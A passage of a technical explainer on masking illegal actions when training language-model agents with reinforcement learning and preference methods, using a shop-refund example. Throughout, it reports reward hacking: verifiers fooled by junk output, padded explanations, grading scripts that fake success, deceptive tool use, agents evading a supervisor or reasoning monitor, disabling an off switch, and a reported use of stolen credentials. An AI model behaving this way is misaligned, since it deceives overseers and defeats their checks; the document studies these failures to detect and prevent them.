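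The last column applies to a softmax over these three choices and is per unit of learning rate. In the third row, the update makes the wrong refund less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to malformed calls. In this simple case, the rise in malformed calls is small and reverses once the right refund becomes more likely than the wrong one.

The effect can be stronger for answers that reach the length limit. If longer reasoning tends to be more accurate, training rewards it, and more answers then run past the limit without any penalty. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, describe the trade-off for a single problem with an equation that amounts to:

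$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{finished})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{finished})$$

If 60% of answers finish and half of those are correct, overall accuracy is 30%. If only 40% finish and 65% of those are correct, overall accuracy falls to 26%. A loss that ignores truncated answers improves accuracy among finished answers but does not directly train the model to finish.

He et al. compared the same three treatments for truncated answers, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At the start of a similar run, about 40% of answers were too long. When the trainer ignored truncated answers completely, truncation increased and overall training accuracy fell, although accuracy on the finished answers kept rising. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking. With no mask, overall accuracy rose, at first mostly because more answers finished within the limit. The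 results of the intermediate treatment fell between those of the other two, as in the refund example.

With a limit of 32,000 tokens, where few answers are cut off, all three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024. The model trained without a mask also used fewer tokens. He and colleagues therefore dropped the masks from their final method.

The result for void turns may differ because training reinforces long reasoning when it leads to correct answers, whereas void turns rarely occur in successful rollouts, so the reward does little to reinforce them. Keeping the void turns also made training unstable. The test scores in *SimpleTIR* cover every problem, so the method couldn't improve them just by failing to answer the hard ones.

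A developer who uses a loss mask should record the share of rollouts it removes and the reason for each removal, and should measure success over all rollouts. If both the removed share and the accuracy on the remaining rollouts rise, the mask may be hiding failures. Removing many rollouts also leaves a smaller batch to learn from.

### Masking only some truncated answers

A method from March 2026 leaves out only some truncated answers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained models to write code and set an answer's advantage to zero only if it met four conditions:

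1. It reached the maximum length.
2. The checker didn't mark it as incorrect, so it was either correct or incomplete.
3. Its last 128 tokens differed from the 128 before them, which rules out simple repetition.
4. A random draw with probability *ρ* selected it.

The truncated answers still count in the group's average reward. If *ρ* is 0.3, the method removes the penalty from 30% of the eligible answers. The average penalty for failing to finish is then 70% of the usual one, so the model still has a reason to finish.

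Masking more answers made outputs grow longer and reduced their diversity faster. It also made accuracy peak earlier, but at a lower level. Masking 30% of the eligible answers lengthened outputs about as quickly as masking all truncated answers, and training was more stable than with full masking or no masking.

The baseline in the main comparison was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The complete method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, from 20.4% to 24.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 36.3% to 38.7%. The method also changed the sampling temperature, so these gains don't measure the effect of the mask alone.

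Both groups found problems with masking every truncated answer. They chose different approaches partly because He and colleagues wanted to shorten the answers of a model that already wrote too much, while Li and colleagues wanted to encourage longer solutions. Their results differ on whether a tight limit early in training does lasting harm. Answers in the mathematics experiments became longer and more accurate once the researchers raised the limit, but in the coding experiments a tight initial limit reduced length and diversity even after the researchers relaxed it. The two projects used different models and tasks, so developers who plan to raise the limit later should test this on their own model.

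## What masks do to reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward in a way the designer didn't intend. A legality mask prevents exploits that depend on malformed output, but not those made of legal calls. It can also create new exploits, for example by forcing the agent to invent an argument or by revealing information the agent shouldn't have.

### Exploits that need malformed output

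*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a two-stage verifier, the part of the system that checks answers and assigns rewards. Hand-written rules checked each answer, and a small language model then rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. Fine-tuning the small model raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed test set. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward surged while a separate judge, GPT-4o, found no matching improvement and later a steep decline. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as `{` or with long runs of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as correct.

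On problems with numerical answers, a mask that allows only a number would block both tricks. In the shop, a refund amount must be a number, so it can't contain `{`. But `finish` accepts any text, so `finish("{")` is a legal call. A mask therefore protects a verifier only in fields with tightly restricted values.

A better verifier also protects the free-text fields. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of wrong answers made of empty symbols, while xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted 0.2%. During policy training with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement.

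*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes two exploits in medical question answering, where the model should reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. Some outputs put the reasoning outside its tags, and others revealed the answer early without detailed reasoning. A grammar that requires both blocks in the right order prevents the first exploit, but the model can still write the answer in the first line of the reasoning block, because any text is legal there.

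A mask can also stop a format reward from reinforcing useless calls. Suppose the shop gives 0.5 for a well-formed call and 1 more for the right refund. Early in training, a group of four rollouts contains two useless but well-formed calls and two malformed ones. The average reward is 0.25, so the well-formed calls get an advantage of +0.25 and become more likely. With a mask, all four calls are well formed and get 0.5, so every advantage is zero.

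Closing the exploit doesn't teach the agent the task, though. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions. One version of the reward checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every explanation did, so 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal, and their quality hardly changed.

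### Legal calls with bad content

Suppose the shop rewards its agent with the customer's satisfaction score, which averages 0.8 after the correct $70 refund and 0.9 after a $100 refund. If half the rollouts in a group choose each amount, their advantages are −0.05 and +0.05, which GRPO scales to −1 and +1 by dividing by the standard deviation. A small difference in satisfaction therefore trains the agent strongly towards overpaying, and a legality mask doesn't prevent this because both refunds are legal.

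Documented cases follow the same pattern. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used its verifier as a reward in some reinforcement-learning experiments. In search tasks that needed only one call to write data, the agent learned to fill that call with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging the content and led it to accept wrong results. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a general check on output style to the verifier.

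*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that wrote both coding tasks and the programs that grade them. In early runs, the agent often wrote grading scripts that reported success without running real tests, because this took less work. A mask for the programming language would allow such a script because it is a valid program.

A model can also make a tool call only for show. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tests for a deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes what appears to be OpenAI's explanation. According to that explanation, a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, so the model used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The comment is second-hand evidence for the cause, but the exploit it describes uses permitted calls.

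Arunkumar and colleagues measured this kind of exploit more precisely. Their access-control rules, called gates, allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The model had to name the features responsible for each decision. A program can compute those features, so the researchers could score every explanation exactly, even while training the model on a flawed reward.

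One flawed reward checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. A sufficient list stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so the model padded its explanations. In one late example it named eight features where three were enough. The flawed reward reached 0.940, while the true score on gates the model hadn't seen in training fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871. A mask that allows only real feature names would not prevent this exploit, because the padding consists of real names.

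In ten replication runs with other models and settings, this reward always gave a lower true score than the exact reward, though by varying amounts. All the experiments concern explanations of gate decisions, so they don't show how often tool-using agents pad their arguments.

### Valid but uninformative output in GrammarRL

GrammarRL is the clearest measured case of this problem under an actual mask. Every output followed the grammar, so differences in reward came only from content. Tuccio and colleagues trained models on the direct reward alone (how likely the output is), the reverse reward alone (how well the output preserves the input), and the combined reward.

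Four of the 18 models trained on a single reward scored below the untrained model with greedy decoding. The largest drop was on CoNLL, the name-extraction task, where training on the reverse reward alone cut the 8B model's F1 from 0.752 to 0.597. But neither reward is bad in general, since the reverse reward alone gave the best results on Web of Science at 3B and 8B, and the direct reward alone gave the best CoNLL result at 8B (0.861).

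The researchers examined the 1B model's errors to see what each reward encouraged. In gloss translation, `X` is a legal but generic term. They use "trap tokens" for `THERE-DESC` and `THEREFORE-DESC`, the forced output in the earlier example. The table shows the average number of times these tokens occurred in 2,000 test outputs.

| Weight on the reverse reward | `X` | `THERE-DESC` | `THEREFORE-DESC` | BLEU |
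|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct only) | 115 | 33 | 7 | 0.456 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 46 | 13 | 0.541 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 67 | 18 | 0.570 |
| 0.75 | 54 | 90 | 24 | 0.576 |
| 1 (reverse only) | 51 | 140 | 36 | 0.554 |

As the weight on the reverse reward rises, the generic term becomes rarer and the trap tokens become more common. Some uses of `X` may be correct, so the trend matters more than the counts.

One test sentence shows why the direct reward fails. Beam search on the untrained model replaced three content words with `X` and dropped others. This output had a BLEU score of only 11 out of 100, but its direct reward was −1.02, close to the correct translation's −0.98. Its reverse reward was the lowest of the four outputs compared, because three copies of `X` carry little information about the original sentence.

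In CoNLL, an empty field is always legal. The untrained 1B model left empty 8.56% of the fields that should have contained a name. Training on the direct reward raised this to 23.71%, and training on the reverse reward lowered it to 2.12%. Yet F1 was lower with the reverse reward alone (0.548) than with the direct reward alone (0.597). Tuccio and colleagues suggest that the model trained on the reverse reward filled fields that should have stayed empty, or filled fields with the wrong names.

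These errors fit the incentives of each reward, but the error counts come from the 1B model and can't directly explain the 8B model's drop. That drop also comes from a single training run. The results show that output can be perfectly valid despite a large loss of quality.

### Invented arguments

A mask creates a new exploit when it forces the agent to supply an argument that has no correct value. For example, if a customer asks about another shop's order and the schema has no `"none"` option, the agent has to pick one of the visible orders. Refunding that order may still please the customer and earn a high reward, and training then makes the agent more likely to pick an unrelated order the next time.

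Adding an exit solves this only if the reward favors using it. The empty field in CoNLL was such an exit, and training on the reverse reward made the model use it less. The shop should therefore include training conversations where `"none"` is the right answer, and not reward refunds in them even if the simulated customer is happy.

### What a mask gives away

A mask can reveal facts about the environment as well as the rules. In chess notation, for example, the marks for check and checkmate would show the model which moves give check or checkmate. *VAM* left out these marks and didn't measure how much they would have helped the model.

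Even with plain notation, a mask can reveal hidden information if a move's legality depends on it. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess where players can't see the opponent's pieces, a pawn can move diagonally only to capture. A mask that allows the diagonal move therefore reveals that an enemy piece is on the destination square.

In the shop, a mask that limits refunds to an order's total reveals that total before the agent has searched for it. If the reward also favours short conversations, the agent can learn to skip the search. The leak is worse if the developer builds masks from the answers to the training cases. A mask that permits only the order with the broken lamp lets the agent earn a high reward without learning to find that order.

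To test for leaks, a developer can train two small models to predict the correct refund, one from the conversation alone and the other from the conversation and the mask. If the second is clearly more accurate, the mask contains information that the agent should have worked out or looked up. To fix this, the developer can build the mask only from facts that the agent may use, and check the remaining rules after the agent has written the call.

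### Credit for an action the environment replaced

When a program changes an illegal action instead of masking it, training can reward the agent for the illegal action. Suppose the program reduces a $700 refund to $100 and the customer gives a high score. If the trainer credits the tokens the agent wrote, it makes `700` more likely. Penalizing the agent when the program corrects it can offset this, as in the earlier comparison of replacement and projection.

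In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse what agents learn when the environment doesn't always execute the action the agent chose. They add a function to the usual model of reinforcement learning that gives the probability that the environment executes action *a* when the agent follows policy *π* in state *s*. For a legality mask, this function is the masked policy. It can also describe a supervisor who overrides some actions, or a robot with a damaged arm. In each case, the learning rule determines whether the agent ignores the change or adapts to it.

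Three of the rules they study keep a table of values, where each entry estimates the future reward from taking an action in a state. After each step, the rule moves an entry towards the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. The rules differ in the next action they use for that estimate:

- **Q-learning** uses the action with the highest value in the table, even if the environment would block it.
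- **Virtual Sarsa** draws an action from the agent's own policy, before any modification.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that the environment actually executed.

Evolution strategies, the fourth method, keep no such table. They try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if actions were not modified, provided the agent keeps experiencing every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for modifications in later steps but not in the current one. An agent that directly maximises total reward accounts for both.

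### Getting around a supervisor

The main experiment lets the agent do a task either in a simulation or for real. The agent can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The honest option earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while the exploit earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent uses the exploit, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort, which carries a 3-point penalty.

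The table also includes two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment replaces most of its actions with random ones.

| Learning rule | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | No | Yes |
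| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploit | Yes | No |

Q-learning keeps trying the exploit even though the supervisor nearly always stops it. When the supervisor intervenes, the environment executes the abort, so the 3-point loss counts against the abort rather than the exploit. The exploit keeps the high value it gained the few times random exploration made the simulated agent behave differently.

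Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is honest in the simulation and uses the exploit in reality. The environment sends the agent to the task it didn't choose 10% of the time, so this policy earns an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, compared with 1.8 for honest behaviour in both places. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs on this task, but the environment has only three states before the end of an episode, and none of the tests used a neural network.

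Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here, although they earn less, because their repeated attempts to exploit the flaw in the reward make it obvious to the supervisor. The whisky example shows the disadvantage of ignoring modifications, because an agent should learn to avoid damaging itself even if it shouldn't learn to avoid supervision.

A developer can sometimes choose between these outcomes by deciding which action to record. If the trainer records the action the agent proposed, the modification becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to account for it. This would stop the Q-learning agent from drinking the whisky. Recording the proposed action works only if the policy affects the modification solely through its choice in the current state, so it doesn't work if a supervisor simulates the agent elsewhere.

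### What this implies for masks

The Q-learning theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore a permanent mask. The agent never experiences a blocked action, so the mask doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. The estimated value of a blocked action stays at the initial guess, or changes only through what a neural network learns from other states.

Most language-model training uses policy gradients instead. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, in one small extra experiment. It behaved differently from the other four methods, and they left a precise account to future work. The proof in the section on the policy update gives a partial answer. A correctly masked update follows the gradient of the reward that the masked agent earns, so training should favour policies that adapt to the mask, as evolution strategies do.

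The risk of reward hacking depends on whether the agent can influence the mask. The agent can't change a fixed $100 limit on refunds. But if the mask permits refunds on any order that a search has returned, the agent can make more refunds available by searching for other customers' orders. If those refunds earn a reward, training reinforces the extra searches.

An agent can also learn to get around a mask that depends on its reasoning. Suppose a monitor blocks `refund` whenever the reasoning mentions the satisfaction score. Training then favours reasoning that doesn't mention the score, whether or not the agent's aim has changed. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. A mask used for oversight should therefore depend on facts the agent can't change, such as the supervisor's own approval record.

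### Permission masks as a safeguard

It is reasonable to treat a permission mask as a safety measure, because it blocks an unauthorised $140 refund however large the reward would be. The agent also never receives a reward for such a refund during training, so training can't reinforce it.

Permission rules written as code are also easier to examine than a neural network. The gates in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments have ten features, each with a limited number of values, so a program can list all 124,416 possible situations and record the decision in each. A shop with similarly simple rules could check every case before training starts.

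But a permission mask can make wrong decisions when its rules are incomplete or out of date. Arunkumar and colleagues removed one rule at a time from a gate to imitate an outdated policy. Removing the most important rule produced the wrong decision in 10.11% of all situations, or about 12,600. Removing the least important one changed the decision in 2.29%. These shares count every situation equally, so the error rate in real use could be much higher or lower. Listing the situations reveals a missing rule only if someone knows the correct decisions.

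The shop's limit has a gap of this kind because the mask checks each call separately, so the agent can issue two $70 refunds and pay out $140 without approval. The mask should instead apply the limit to the total refunded on the order. Even then, the agent can write `finish("We'll refund the full $140")`, because the mask doesn't restrict promises in free text.

An agent may also find a route that the rules don't cover, because a computer can execute actions that nobody authorised. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in a pre-release test used stolen credentials to enter part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

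A permission mask is a useful safeguard against specific actions that someone has correctly described in advance, but the agent can still hack the reward with actions that the rules permit.

### Checks on reward, arguments and action counts

The most important check is to compare the reward with an independent measure of success. At each checkpoint, *From Accuracy to Robustness* sampled answers to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o grade them. Testing the verifier on a fixed set of answers wasn't enough, because the fine-tuned verifier had improved on that test before the policy learned to fool the verifier. GPT-4o can also make mistakes, so a shop should prefer facts it can verify, such as whether the right order received the right amount, and have a person review a sample of the replies.

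In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier's reward rose during a language model's training while correctness fell. A correction based on audits reversed the trend.

A developer can also test a verifier before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations with known true scores and counted how often it preferred the worse one, with ties counting as half. The verifier that checked only the decision preferred the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The verifier that the model exploited by padding preferred it 20.8% of the time. They also measured whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average, because random errors mainly weakened learning, while scoring too high led to padding. The shop could run the same test with pairs of refunds, such as $70 and $100 for one broken lamp.

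An argument audit examines the content of legal calls. For each refund, a program can check that the order number appeared in the customer's message or a search result, and that the amount matches the damaged item. An argument with no such source is probably invented. *K2-Horizon* audits its grading scripts with a language model that reads each script's code and execution record. The model checks that the script runs real tests and gives different results before and after the correct fix.

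The last check is to count how often the agent uses each legal action and argument. The padded explanations named more features within the first third of training, but their word counts remained unremarkable. The padding persisted on a set of 14 public access-control policies but was not visible in the overall F1 score. Counting the right item can therefore reveal an exploit that average scores and output length do not show.

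For the shop, these counts would be useful:

| Count | Warning sign | Possible exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds per order | More orders with two or more refunds | Splitting a payment to avoid approval |
| Refund amounts | More refunds of exactly $100 | Paying extra to raise the satisfaction score |
| Searches whose results the agent doesn't use | A rising share | Collecting a reward for using tools |
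| `"none"` in cases where it is correct | A falling share | Inventing an order number |
| Refunds without a search | A rising share | Reading the answer from the mask |

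## Masks in preference-based fine-tuning

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on comparisons between outputs, such as a reviewer's choice of a $70 refund over a $100 one. The comparisons can train a separate reward model, whose scores guide reinforcement learning, or they can train the policy directly, as in DPO. Both methods usually measure the policy against a frozen reference model, and a mask can distort that measurement.

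### Training the reward model

A reward model gives each output a score *r*. For a pair with preferred output *y⁺* and rejected output *y⁻*, the usual loss is −log σ(*r*(*y⁺*) − *r*(*y⁻*)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A mask changes which outputs people compare, but it doesn't change the formula, because the loss contains no policy probabilities.

If every output in the preference comparisons came from a masked policy, the reward model was never trained on malformed calls, and its scores for them are unreliable. This does little harm while the mask stays on. If the policy later trains without the mask, it may learn to produce malformed text that the reward model happens to score highly.

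Comparisons of unmasked outputs can have the opposite problem. Suppose 90% of the shop's pairs compare a legal call with a malformed one, and the other 10% compare two legal refunds. A reward model that checks only the format gets all of the legal-malformed pairs right and half of the refund pairs, for an accuracy of 95%. It would still give a $70 refund and a $100 refund the same score. The developer should therefore report accuracy on pairs of legal outputs separately.

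### The KL charge for forced tokens

Reinforcement learning on a learned reward usually includes a KL penalty. According to *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), the penalty prevents over-optimisation of the reward and keeps the model fluent. In the common form, the trainer subtracts *β* log(π / π_ref) from the reward for each sampled token, where *β* is the penalty's weight.

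Suppose the trainer masks the policy but not the reference. At the start of a call, `{"` is the only legal token, so its masked probability is 1. The reference puts most of its probability on ordinary text and gives `{"` only 0.02. The penalty is log(1 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm), even though no other token was legal. With *β* = 0.05, one such token reduces the reward by about 0.2, and ten reduce it by about 2.

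In the shop, the agent makes three calls to search, issue a refund and send a final reply. With ten such tokens in each call, the penalty is about 5.9 for the full sequence and about 2 for an immediate `finish`. If the correct refund earns 1 and the immediate reply earns 0, the totals are −4.9 and −2, so the agent learns to skip the search and the refund. If it could also answer in plain text without a call, it would learn to avoid tools entirely.

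The general formula separates this charge from the useful part of the penalty. Let *Z*_ref be the reference's legal mass, and let a prime mark a masked distribution. For a legal token, π_ref equals *Z*_ref times π′_ref, so:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi'_{\text{ref}})+\log\frac{1}{Z_{\text{ref}}}$$

The first term compares how the two models choose among legal tokens. The second is a fixed penalty for reaching a state where the reference model gives illegal tokens some probability. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) derive this second term in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* by comparing a masked model with its unmasked version, and show that the penalties add up over the output. They also show that masking gives the closest legal distribution to the unmasked model, so no legal policy can avoid the penalty.

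A probability of 0.02 for all ten tokens is a severe case, because a model that has already written `{"tool` usually assigns high probability to more JSON. If the first token has a probability of 0.02 and the other nine have 0.9 each, the penalty for the call is only 0.24 units. Real formats can be worse. In an algebra example from Reddy and colleagues, where the answer had to be a JSON object with one field, the legal mass was near zero for the first tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout.

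The effect also depends on where the code applies the KL penalty. If the penalty is part of the reward, the policy gradient also penalizes earlier choices, including the choice to call a tool. In GRPO, the penalty is often a separate term of the loss, as in *VAM*. A forced token always has a masked probability of 1, so its penalty term has no gradient and the agent doesn't learn to avoid calls, even though the logged KL is high.

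Even then, the mismatch can weaken the penalty at tokens where the policy has a choice. *MDPO* (2025) lists three common estimates of the KL from a single sampled token, with *d* = π_ref / π:

| Estimate | Formula | Value at the forced token |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log *d* | 3.9 |
| k2 | (log *d*)² / 2 | 7.7 |
| k3 | *d* − 1 − log *d* | 2.9 |

On average, k3 normally equals the true KL because the reference's probabilities sum to one over the tokens the policy can draw. If the policy is masked and the reference is not, those probabilities sum only to *Z*_ref, so k3 is too low by 1 − *Z*_ref on average. When k3 is used as a loss term, its average pull on the policy towards the reference is also *Z*_ref times the proper strength. If *Z*_ref is 0.02, the pull is 50 times too weak.

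### Masking the reference too

The remedy is to apply the saved mask to the reference's logits before computing the penalty. The table compares the four combinations for one forced token whose unmasked probability is 0.1 in the policy and 0.02 in the reference.

| Policy | Reference | Charge in nats | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Masked | 0 | No charge for a forced choice |
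| Masked | Unmasked | 3.9 | Penalises entry into the tool call |
| Unmasked | Masked | −2.3 | Pays the policy for finding legal text unlikely |
| Unmasked | Unmasked | 1.6 | Penalises the policy for learning the format |

Tuccio and colleagues use the last combination in GrammarRL. It can reward the policy for losing legal mass, which is easy to miss because the penalty is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical. The tokens come from a masked sampler, so the average penalty also contains log(*Z* / *Z*_ref), which is negative if the policy's legal mass falls below the reference's. If the policy's legal mass drops from 0.02 to 0.01, this term lowers the penalty at that token by 0.7 nats.

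The drawback of masking both models is that the penalty no longer reflects changes in the probability of illegal actions. In the four-action example from the start, suppose the reference gives every action 0.25, while the policy gives the illegal $700 refund 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The KL between the unmasked models is 1.2 nats, but the KL between the masked models is zero, so the penalty does nothing to stop the unmasked policy from drifting this far.

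A developer can reduce the mismatch itself by fine-tuning the model on correct tool calls before freezing a copy as the reference. The reference may then give each forced token a probability of 0.98, in which case ten such tokens lower the reward by 0.01 at *β* = 0.05, even without a mask on the reference.

Another way to raise the reference model's legal mass is to let the model write a draft first. In Reddy and colleagues' method, the model writes an unconstrained draft, which is added to the context, and then writes the structured answer under the mask. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% on grade-school mathematics problems in a strict JSON format. They changed only the decoding, without any training, so the benefit for a KL penalty is an inference from their formula.

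Some recommender systems replace the penalty with a supervised loss. These systems generate a short code for each item, and only some codes belong to real items, so a code can be illegal just as a tool call can. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) mask the illegal codes during generation and add 0.1 times the supervised loss on recorded choices to the reinforcement-learning loss. The recorded items are all legal, so a supervised loss computed without the mask also keeps the policy's total probability on legal codes high. In the shop, the equivalent is to keep training on a set of correct calls. This requires good examples, and it pulls the policy towards them even where the policy has found something better.

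Whatever the developer chooses, log(1 / *Z*_ref) is worth recording separately from the penalty, because a high value may point to a missing exit.

### NLPO's learned mask

Masks entered preference-based fine-tuning early, as a way to make PPO stable over a large vocabulary. Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, suspected that the number of possible tokens (about 50,000 for GPT-2) caused much of the instability. Their method, NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization), borrows the idea of invalid-action masking from game agents, but it removes tokens that seem irrelevant, whether or not they are legal:

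1. A second model, the masking policy, starts as a copy of the policy.
2. At each position, the masking policy's top-p tokens form the permitted set, with *p* = 0.9 in the standard version.
3. The policy samples from that set, and PPO updates it on a reward that includes a KL penalty.
4. After a fixed number of updates, the program replaces the masking policy with a fresh copy of the policy.

The mask therefore lags behind the policy. Sifa and colleagues see it as a second constraint alongside the KL penalty, which ties the policy to the original model. The mask ties it instead to a recent version that has been trained further on the task.

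The tests of NLPO covered seven tasks: continuing film reviews, writing a sentence from given concepts, summarising news, describing table data, translating, answering questions about stories, and chatting. Most of the rewards were automatic measures such as BLEU, but the review task used a learned classifier of positive sentiment. The detailed results published for the review task, using GPT-2, report sentiment, where higher is better, and perplexity, where lower means more natural text.

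| Training on film reviews | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, *p* = 0.9 | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, *p* = 0.5 | 0.588 | 32.4 |
| NLPO, *p* = 0.1 | 0.579 | 32.5 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without the KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

The mask added 0.009 to the sentiment score, and tighter masks lowered it. Removing the KL penalty had a far larger effect. Both methods then reached high sentiment scores, but their text was much less natural, so the mask didn't replace the penalty as a defence against reward hacking.

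When both methods followed supervised training, NLPO beat PPO on the automatic measures across the seven tasks, and human raters also preferred NLPO across the five tasks they judged. Its advantage on individual measures was sometimes small or absent. On the film reviews, for example, PPO had the higher sentiment score (0.626 against 0.620), and NLPO had the lower perplexity.

Sifa and colleagues also trained a reward model on human choices. Raters compared sentences from a supervised model with sentences from a model that had also been trained with NLPO. The researchers used 417 of these pairs to train an 11-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 69.5 on a scale where guessing scores 50. In a new comparison, raters preferred the policy trained on this reward 682 times and a policy trained on an automatic measure 587 times. This is modest evidence that a reward model can learn from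 a masked policy's samples, but the researchers did not run the same experiment without masking.

A mask built from the model's own probabilities can block useful actions, while a rule-based mask does so only by mistake. If the initial shop agent gives `refund` a probability of 0.03 after a complaint, the top-p set may leave it out. The agent then never tries a refund, so it gets no reward that would make refunds more likely. Sifa and colleagues acknowledge that the mask removes actions it should keep when the initial model knows too little about the task. They found supervised training beforehand especially important for the concept and table tasks, where a KL penalty towards the raw model led the policy to repeat parts of its input.

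The published pseudocode also writes the PPO ratio without the mask, which, read literally, is naive masking. At *p* = 0.9, the top-*p* set excludes at most a tenth of the lagged copy's probability, but it can exclude more of the current policy's probability once the two policies differ. DeepSeek's later Keep Sampling Mask avoids both problems and needs no lagged copy.

### Where DPO's loss changes under a mask

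DPO's loss for one pair is:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

The expression in square brackets is the margin. It starts at zero, when the policy and the reference are identical, and grows as the policy comes to favour the preferred output more than the reference does.

The loss comes from the policy that would be best under a reward *r* and a KL penalty of weight *β*. That policy multiplies the reference's probability of each output by *e* to the power *r*/*β* and rescales the results to sum to one. If only legal outputs are allowed, the formula stays the same for them, and the rescaling factor *N* sums over legal outputs alone:

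$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{N_{\text{legal}}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log N_{\text{legal}}$$

A comparison depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards, so *N*, which is the same for both, cancels. Conditioning on the whole output being legal divides both probabilities by the same number, which also cancels, as it does in RLOO. A developer whose sampler conditions this way, for example by rejection sampling, can therefore use the ordinary DPO loss with unmasked probabilities.

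*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DPO's derivation assumes an optimum over arbitrary policies, which a real network can't always reach. Restricting the policy to legal outputs doesn't remove this problem, but it adds no new one of the same kind, because the restricted optimum still has an exact formula.

A token mask is different because each output has its own divisor, the product of the legal masses along its path. With *S*(*y*) as the sum of log *Z* over the tokens of *y*, masking both models changes the margin to:

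$$\text{margin}'=\text{margin}-\left[S_\pi(y^+)-S_{\text{ref}}(y^+)\right]+\left[S_\pi(y^-)-S_{\text{ref}}(y^-)\right]$$

The two brackets belong to different outputs, so they generally don't cancel unless every legal next token is equally likely to lead to a legal complete output, in which case the two methods agree. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this condition is exact and bounds the distortion at one step by the logarithm of the ratio of the largest to the smallest chance of a legal ending.

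### A search preferred to a refund

The example of the customer with the mistyped order number shows what can go wrong. As before, the model starts with `refund` 90% of the time, and 1% of those calls are legal. It starts with `search` the other 10% of the time, and 90% of those calls are legal. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is only one legal call of each kind and that a reviewer prefers the search.

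Here, the bound from *Attention Meets Reachability* is log(0.9 / 0.01) = 4.5 nats, and the actual KL divergence from the token-masked distribution to the conditioned one is about 1.8 nats.

Now suppose the only effect of DPO with unmasked probabilities is to make the model even less likely to write a real order number after `refund`, so the legal mass there falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

| | Before | After |
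|---|---|---|
| Unmasked probability of the legal search | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Unmasked probability of the legal refund | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| Refunds if the sampler conditions on whole legal calls | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Refunds under a token mask | 90% | 90% |
| Margin from unmasked probabilities | 0 | 2.3 |
| Margin from token-masked probabilities | 0 | 0 |

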